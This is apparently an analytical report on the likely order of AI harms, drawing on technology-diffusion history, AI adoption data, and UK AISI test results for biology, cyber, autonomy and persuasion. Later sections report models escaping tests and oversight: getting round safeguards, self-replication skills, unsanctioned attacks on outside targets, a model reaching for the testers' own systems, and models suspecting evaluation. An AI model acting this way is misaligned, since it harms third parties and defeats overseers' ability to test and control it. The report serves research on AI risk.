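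A usable claim could involve two events. In the first, AI-enabled attacks cost $10 billion worldwide in a calendar year. In the second, a national statistics office attributes a 5% fall in employment to AI. The claim might be that, if at least one of these happens by the end of 2036, there is a 70% chance that the first will happen before the second. The second event depends on a statistics office being able to separate AI from other causes, which the Bank of Korea could not do for the fall in youth employment. If no office can, the claim may come out true only because cyberattacks are easier to count.

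If one of the harms is rare, the test may reach its deadline before that harm occurs. With the illustrative yearly rates of 1, 0.3 and 0.03, all three harms would happen within ten years only about a quarter of the time. Most tests would end without a catastrophe, leaving the most important part of the claim unresolved. A decade without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence that catastrophe comes last, because such a decade would occur 74% of the time if the yearly rate were 3% and 90% of the time if it were 1%.

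### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can make a forecast false by acting on it. Suppose companies respond to a warning about break-ins by improving their defences, which halves the rate of security failures from 1 a year to 0.5. With the other illustrative rates unchanged, the chance of the usual order falls from 68% to 55%. If social disruption then comes first, the forecaster looks wrong because companies acted on the warning.

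Responses to the first harm can also change the timing of later ones. After each major nuclear accident, engineers redesigned plants or retrained operators. Some experts conclude that past accidents can't be used to predict future ones, since the next accident will happen at a different sort of plant. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from experience. They found that the yearly rate of costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986, but has been roughly level since. This gives both sides some support, because the accidents prompted changes that altered the rate, and the new rate then held steady long enough to measure.

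AI companies might respond less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. A warning shot convinces the competitors that a disaster would do more damage than they had thought. But a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser alike, so the extra damage cancels out when a company compares racing with holding back. The warning could even speed up the race if each company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Only a change in the rewards, such as legal liability for the damage or a rule that the winner must share its gains, makes the companies slow down. This result depends on the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing. If a company could still profit from second place, it would have less reason to hurry after a warning.

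Forecasters could allow for such responses by making their forecasts conditional. A forecaster could give one probability for the usual order if governments pass no new rules after the first major AI-enabled attack, and another if they pass rules of a kind specified in advance. Only the forecast whose condition was met could then be scored. Forecasters could also leave a sealed forecast with a third party until the deadline. That would stop it from influencing events, but a forecaster who expected a catastrophe would have to keep the warning secret.

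## What earlier technologies show

The order of AI harms depends partly on how long employers take to adopt AI. Economists have measured similar lags for earlier technologies, and most lasted decades, though they have become much shorter. Some harms from those technologies required only a single user, while others appeared only once millions of people used them, so their histories are a rough test of which kind of harm comes sooner.

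### How long earlier technologies took to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In an earlier version of the paper (2008), the average was 47 years and the median was 35.

They infer the date of adoption from how use of the technology grew afterwards. In simplified form, their model is

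*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *v* − *D*),

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount in use in year *t* (the tonnage of steamships, for example), *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ten years after adoption it adds about *c*/10 a year, and after a century only *c*/100. So if steam shipping is still growing steeply in one country and has levelled off in another, the first country probably adopted it later. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

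The method failed for almost a third of the 1,278 estimates, which had a country adopting a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn discarded these. Among the rest, newer technologies clearly spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it appeared.

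That trend cannot continue at the same rate. Personal computers date from 1973 and had a lag of about 14 years, so a fall of 4.3 years per decade would have brought the lag to zero by about 2006. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, and found that recent lags vary a good deal.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
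|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

4G, which had the shortest lag, was an upgrade, and the phone companies that installed it already had masts, licences and customers. Solar power needed new equipment and had a longer lag than cars. AI software is like 4G because people can reach it through devices they already own, but using AI to run factory machines may be closer to solar power.

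These lags also depend on the start date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. For AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives a much shorter lag than counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s. A short lag shows only that a technology has arrived, not how much people use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries, once they had adopted a technology, used it about half as intensively as rich ones did.

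### Electric motors and British wages

Electric motors took decades to become common in factories. The economic historian Paul David made them the standard example of slow adoption in a 1990 essay on the dynamo and the computer. Around 1900, motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to the summary in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor (Devine, 1983).

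Factory owners had good reason to wait, since they had working plants built around steam or water power and it didn't pay to scrap them. Many added motors to the existing equipment, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The large gains came when firms built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, these factories could be lighter and on one floor, and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cheaper electricity from regional power stations also helped from about 1914.

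American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright attribute the faster growth only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, industrial wages had risen by half or more, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

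The motor figures also show how far apart two harms from one technology could be. Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve:

share in use = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the year in which the share reaches 50% and *k* is the speed. A curve through 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1919 has a *k* of about 0.155. It predicts 82% for 1929, close to the actual figure, and puts the 1% mark in 1889. If one harm had required electric motors to drive 1% of machinery and another had required 50%, the second would have come 30 years after the first.

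Slow wage growth during the Industrial Revolution is the usual example of a social harm that lasted for decades. According to estimates in Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning earnings divided by the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that profits grew first because new machinery raised the demand for capital, and that wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of those profits to supply the capital the technology needed.

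Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He calculates that Allen's own method should give output growth of 39%, and that Allen's preferred cost-of-living index gives wage growth of 18%, which narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. He also finds that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. Crafts calculates that share by dividing wages by the price of what Britain produced, while Allen had to use the price of what workers bought. The two prices diverged because exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper fast.

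In both accounts, workers' purchasing power lagged behind output for decades. Crafts also finds that steam did little for productivity until after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. But nearly two centuries later, economic historians still disagree about how much workers were harmed and when. That is a reason to doubt that AI's social disruption will begin on a recognisable date.

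### How fast AI is spreading

By number of users, AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. By August 2024, two years after the first mass-market products, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But most of those people used it rarely. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the survey behind the 40% figure implied that generative AI was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

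Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents worked for an organisation that regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Payment records from the finance company Ramp show that 55.9% of its American business customers paid for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses this figure for its headline claim that more than half of businesses now pay for AI, but Ramp's customers are not a representative sample.

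The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes and gets much lower numbers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. On the wider question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The rate is much higher among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots it at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees.

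The S-shaped curve allows a rough comparison with electric motors. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months, which implies a *k* of about 0.5, three times the rate for motors. On that curve, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2028. The comparison favors AI, because a business counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks, while the motor figures measure how much of the machinery ran on electricity.

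Evidence on the depth of use is thinner, but most of it supports the same conclusion. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a Census supplement with a response rate of around 10%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Two thirds of these firms used it only to help with existing tasks, and where workers used generative AI, they mostly used it for writing and editing. However, the paper also reports that the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of the workforce, so counting firms understates how many people work at firms that use AI.

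Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

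Current AI use looks like the stage when factories attached electric motors to steam-era equipment. This stage may be shorter for AI, because businesses can change how an office works without waiting for a building to wear out. They have already adopted AI faster than they expected. In the Census supplement, businesses predicted that about 22% of them would be using AI by autumn 2026, and the actual figure was higher.

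### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers develop a new capability.
2. Companies build products that use it.
3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them.

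Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, may still be too unreliable to draft a contract. Kapoor and Narayanan found about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most of them used decades-old statistical methods. A major reason was safety, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in use. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

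A later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* responds to the user counts by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users turned to one on any given day. It also reports that a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

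The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also doubts that hours of use measure importance, because an official could settle a country's tariff policy in one session with a chatbot.

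The AI Futures Project mainly argues that its scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies are skilled users with few rules to slow them down. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them, over a year earlier than in the scenario. The Project concedes that AI will face more obstacles in industry, where it may need robots and refitted factories.

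The evidence on each side has weaknesses. The 76% and the 12% can both be true only if "clinical decisions" covers much more than checking a diagnosis, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how far doctors rely on AI. The 1% figure is also weak evidence of a lasting barrier. OpenAI soon built a system that chose the thinking model automatically, and use rose dramatically, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Some of what looks like slow human learning therefore results from product settings, which a company can change quickly.

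They also have different adopters in mind. The Census data support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the ordinary employer has barely begun to use AI. But the share of shops and builders using chatbots is irrelevant to how fast AI companies can use AI to improve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that even a self-improving AI faces outside limits such as laws, the need for physical experiments and people's decisions. That dispute is about how much power a few early adopters could gain, which statistics on average adoption don't measure.

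### Six technologies and the harm they did

If harms that need few users come early and harms that need wide use come late, earlier technologies should show the same order. The table gives rough dates for six of them. None killed a million people in a single event, so the last column uses a lower threshold of 1,000 deaths in one event or one year.

| Technology and starting point | First well-known accident or abuse | Wide social effect | 1,000 deaths |
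|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers and railways (high-pressure engine, about 1800) | 1803: boiler explosion at Greenwich | 1840s: British railway boom | 1865: steamboat *Sultana* |
| Cars (Benz's patent, 1886) | 1896: car kills a pedestrian in London | 1920s: about half of American families own one | About 1909: American road deaths in a year |
| Nuclear technology (discovery of fission, 1938) | 1942: fire in a Leipzig laboratory | 1950s: arms race and civil defence | 1945: Hiroshima |
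| Internet (ARPANET, 1969) | 1988: Morris worm | About 2000: half of American adults online | None clearly due to it |
| Dynamite (Nobel's patent, 1867) | 1875: bomb at Bremerhaven | 1880s: bombing campaigns lead to new laws | 1956: army trucks explode in Cali, Colombia |
| Leaded petrol (first sale, 1923) | 1924: poisonings at a New Jersey refinery | By the 1940s: most American petrol contains lead | Date unknown |

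The first accident or abuse came within 20 years in every case, while wide social effects took between one and four decades. This is partly due to the thresholds, since one death or one crashed network is enough to count as a first accident or abuse. The timing of mass deaths is more informative because it varies so much, from about 7 years after the starting point for nuclear technology to 23 for cars, 65 for steam and 89 for dynamite.

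Nuclear technology is the clearest case of catastrophe-like harm that came before wide use. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, when the world had no nuclear power stations. The worst civil reactor accident, at Chernobyl, came 41 years later and could only happen after governments had built reactors and run them for years. Although the American bomb project had only one customer, it needed enormous resources, including about 130,000 workers at its peak. If AI lowers the resources needed for a weapon, the comparison with 1945 understates the danger.

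Dynamite put destructive power in the hands of individuals, as some people fear AI will. In 1875, eight years after Alfred Nobel patented it, a swindler who wanted to sink a ship for the insurance money packed a time bomb in a barrel. It went off on the dock at Bremerhaven and killed about 80 people. Revolutionaries and nationalists took up dynamite in the following decade, and Britain rushed through a law in response in 1883. The abuse came early, as the pattern predicts, but it didn't get much worse. One person can carry only so much dynamite, and an explosion that killed more than 1,000 people took several truckloads. A pathogen has no such limit, because it spreads by itself. Early abuse of a technology therefore shows that people will misuse it, but not how bad the misuse can get.

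In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. This happened more than a decade before most Americans were online, and even longer before newspapers lost much of their advertising to the internet. One attacker was enough to cause the harm, but its size depended on how many other people had adopted the technology. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus, also the work of very few people, infected millions of computers because far more were online by then. Harms of this kind can begin early and peak only after the technology is widely used. Attacks on companies that run AI agents could follow the same course.

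Cars did their worst harm because there were so many of them. American road deaths first passed 1,000 a year in about 1909, when there was roughly one car for every 300 people. The cumulative total reached a million in 1951, and road crashes now kill more than a million people worldwide every year. That toll meets the threshold for a catastrophe, although no single accident does. It does not fit the accumulative pathway that Kasirzadeh describes, however, because road deaths have not left societies less able to withstand the next shock.

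Steam boilers fit the usual order best, but they also show that this order can do little to protect people. Engineers and passengers had more than 60 years of explosions to learn from, and the United States passed laws on steamboat safety in 1838 and 1852. In April 1865, the steamboat *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a hastily patched boiler and over 2,000 people aboard, several times its legal limit. A boiler explosion killed more than 1,100 of them.

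### Harm that people noticed late

Leaded petrol did two kinds of harm on very different schedules. In October 1924, concentrated lead additive poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery, killing five. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year while an expert committee investigated the danger. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Low doses of lead then reached hundreds of millions of people through exhaust fumes and damaged children's brains. Scientists gathered convincing evidence of this only in the 1960s and 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

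For slow harms, then, the date that matters to policy has a further part:

date of recognition = date of harm + time taken to notice it.

Experts took the deaths of 1924 seriously as a warning, but they asked whether petrol would poison motorists and garage workers in the same way the additive had poisoned refinery workers. The larger harm was of a different kind, and no small accident resembled it.

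Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, caused no early accidents. Manufacturers chose them because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and began selling them in the early 1930s. The first warning came in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. A company or government that waited for minor CFC accidents before acting would never have acted. If AI is slowly eroding people's judgement or influence, careful measurement and theory are more likely to reveal it than a log of incidents.

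### Limits of the comparison

The table's list of six technologies exaggerates how often small accidents lead to large ones, because anyone choosing them today already knows what harm they did and is likely to include those with famous disasters. A list of technologies that people merely feared would look different. In 1974, biologists were worried enough about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, to halt some of their own experiments. More than 50 years later, its row in the table would show no mass deaths.

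The dates also depend on how each technology and its harms are defined. If steam-powered cars count as cars, the first known car death was that of the scientist Mary Ward in Ireland in 1869, 17 years before Benz's patent. If the harms of steam include coal smoke, the mass deaths may have begun in the fogs of nineteenth-century London. If they include deaths in the First World War, because railways carried armies to the front in 1914, steam contributed to millions of deaths. A United Nations investigator said social media had played a determining role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, where thousands died in 2017. If that violence counts as a harm of the internet, it fills the empty cell in the internet's row.

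The reasoning may also be circular, because someone who already knows when these harms occurred can easily decide that the Hiroshima bomb needed "few users" and that car deaths needed "wide use". A fair test would have one group sort the harms by the number of users they require, without seeing any dates, and another group date them. With only six technologies, even a perfect match would be modest evidence.

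The largest difference from AI is that none of these technologies could improve itself. Locomotives did not help engineers design better locomotives. Adoption could lag decades behind invention, as it did with electric motors in factories, while the technology stayed much the same. AI models change much faster, so a lag measured for today's models may not apply to their successors.

The earlier technologies also could not act on their own, although the Morris worm came close. Morris meant it to spread slowly, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself and could not stop it once it was released. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but many people received them late because the worm had clogged the network. The worm could use only the few methods of breaking in that Morris had given it, and programmers stopped it within days by blocking them. No earlier technology shows how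 long it would take to stop a program that could look for new methods.

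## What tests of AI models show

Earlier technologies give a rough idea of how long AI capabilities might take to spread, and tests of AI models can help to show when those capabilities appear. Models outscored human specialists on written biology tests before they could hack at an expert level. But they have since broken into whole simulated networks on their own, while the evidence that they help novices in a real laboratory is mixed.

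The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems and compares them with human specialists in several fields.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists at the beginning of 2024. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than theirs, which implies a score of roughly 61%. Models overtook specialists in mid-2024 on questions about why an experiment has gone wrong.

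AISI also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Graders scored each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. In another study, people without expertise planned how to recover a virus from genetic material. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have.

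Someone with a feasible plan must still do the laboratory work. AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because persistent people both ask more questions and do better work. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, access to models did not make novices more successful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Kapoor and Narayanan expect an attacker's lack of practical skill to be an obstacle. It may be, but part of the obstacle in this trial was bad advice, which is becoming less common.

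### Cyberattacks

Most of AISI's cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 95 of them, at four levels of difficulty. AISI rates an "apprentice" task as needing one to three years of human experience and an "expert" task as needing at least ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later they completed half, and one model had become the first to complete an expert task. By May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was completing 71.4% of expert tasks.

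AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on over a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

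Progress soon outpaced even the faster estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would have taken about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months, and models would have reached 8 hours in August 2027. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt. AISI could no longer measure the newest models properly, because its longest task would take an expert only 12 hours.

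AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In late 2025, models rarely got past the early stages of one. By May 2026, a version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 6 of 10 attempts. Those networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. AISI then built a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

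GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The cyber abilities of the best closed models may soon be more widely available. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

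### Autonomy

AISI's autonomy tests measure whether models can do long tasks alone and whether they have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded over 40% of the time. On 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025.

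A model that passes 60% of separate tests could be much less likely to escape, because it would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), get computing power, copy itself and keep the copy running, all without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of those four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. In fact, models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at keeping copies running, and the tests were simpler than the real tasks.

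These tests measure what a model can do, but give little evidence of what it would choose to do. AISI also looks for unwanted behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

### The order in which the abilities appeared

| Date | What models could do in AISI's tests |
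|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Beat specialists on written biology questions |
| Late 2024 | Write feasible laboratory protocols |
| Mid-2025 | Complete hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time |
| 2025 | Complete a first expert-level cyber task |
| Spring 2026 | Attack a small, undefended network from start to finish |
| By December 2026 | Break into a better-secured network with no planted way in |

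Biology comes first in the table, but its results are for answers and plans, while the cyber results are for things the models did. A test can include almost all of a cyberattack because the attack takes place on a computer. Tests of biological ability usually stop where the laboratory work begins, because that work is physical and nobody should complete a dangerous version of it. Biology came first by a year or more if the standard is specialist-level advice, but cyber came first if the standard is carrying out the whole harmful act. No public test shows a model taking a novice all the way to a biological weapon.

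### Safeguards for biology came before safeguards for hacking

AI companies tightened their safeguards in the same order as the table. Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These protections included filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry in its system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests, and added safeguards to match.

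OpenAI and Anthropic took similar steps on hacking in 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI soon limited another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted experts. By October, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic was building cyber safeguards into the models it released to everyone.

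Both companies took their main step on biology six months to a year before their main step on hacking, the reverse of Amodei's order, which put cyber risks first. Because the biological safeguards were precautionary, this doesn't show that he was wrong about the risks. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold that required them, but it had not determined whether the model had done so. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

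A demonstrated ability is one that somebody has seen a model use. A company may reasonably act before then if the possible damage is great enough. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability and someone uses it, *L* is the damage that would follow and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage and has a probability of 1%, while a cyberattack would do $4 billion and has a probability of 50%. The expected losses are $10 billion and $2 billion. If either safeguard would cost $3 billion, the company should guard against the biological attack and not the cyberattack, although the cyberattack is 50 times as likely.

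AISI notes that a kind of misuse is easier to block when the same requests have few harmless uses. People who defend networks need much the same help as people who attack them, so a strict filter on hacking would hinder many legitimate customers.

The dates of safeguards are therefore poor evidence of which harm will come first, and the safeguards themselves may change the order. AISI found ways around the protections of every system it tested. Getting around the protections against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one model and over 7 hours with another released six months later. Protections against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get around. By late 2025, a criminal would probably have found it easier to get a model's help with hacking than with a pathogen.

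### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Researchers have tested persuasion more directly than any other social ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI moved it about 12.9 points more.

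The debaters then trained against the AI for eight hours, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Normally it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

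AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or a professional fundraiser. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether this ability would let a chatbot company sway its users' politics without their knowledge. The study's 3,160 American voters first spent a month getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

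The open conversation raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it touches on work and money, and they added features to the chatbot to prompt such conversations, but 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. This explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If these additional people had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been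 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, five times what the researchers found. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is less persuasive than a real argument. People in the covert group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

The contrast between 21 points and 1 exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's effect on their participants again 5 to 10 months later, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain.

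The earliest conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took place in late 2025, so AI could out-argue expert humans by then. But mass persuasion also requires many people to choose to discuss politics with a chatbot and keep listening. Suppose one voter in 50 had such a conversation just before polling day, and support among them moved by 21 points. The overall result would shift by about 0.4 points, which could decide a very close election but few others. A hacker doesn't need the victim's attention, so the tests of hacking and persuasion fit the argument that attacks come sooner than social disruption.

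Velez and colleagues studied one issue and instructed their chatbot to be discreet. A company could have a larger effect by training a model specifically to persuade, or by slanting its answers on many subjects. The study's results are evidence of a lag between ability and harm, but they don't show how long the lag will last.

### What a test leaves out

A test can show that a harm has become possible, but not when anyone will cause it. Models overtook biologists on AISI's questions in early 2024. Two years later, according to Amodei, nobody had carried out an AI-led biological attack. AISI says its cyber results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended real-world systems.

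Scores can also mislead in either direction. AISI limits how much text a model may process in its timed cyber tests so that it can compare old and new models, but the limit understates what the new ones can do. Cheating may inflate scores, and AISI has caught models attempting it, including one that responded to an accidentally unsolvable test by trying to reach the institute's own testing systems. The series also has gaps. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

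### Models that suspect a test

Researchers usually look for early signs of loss of control by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and seeing what it does. This works best if the model doesn't know it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

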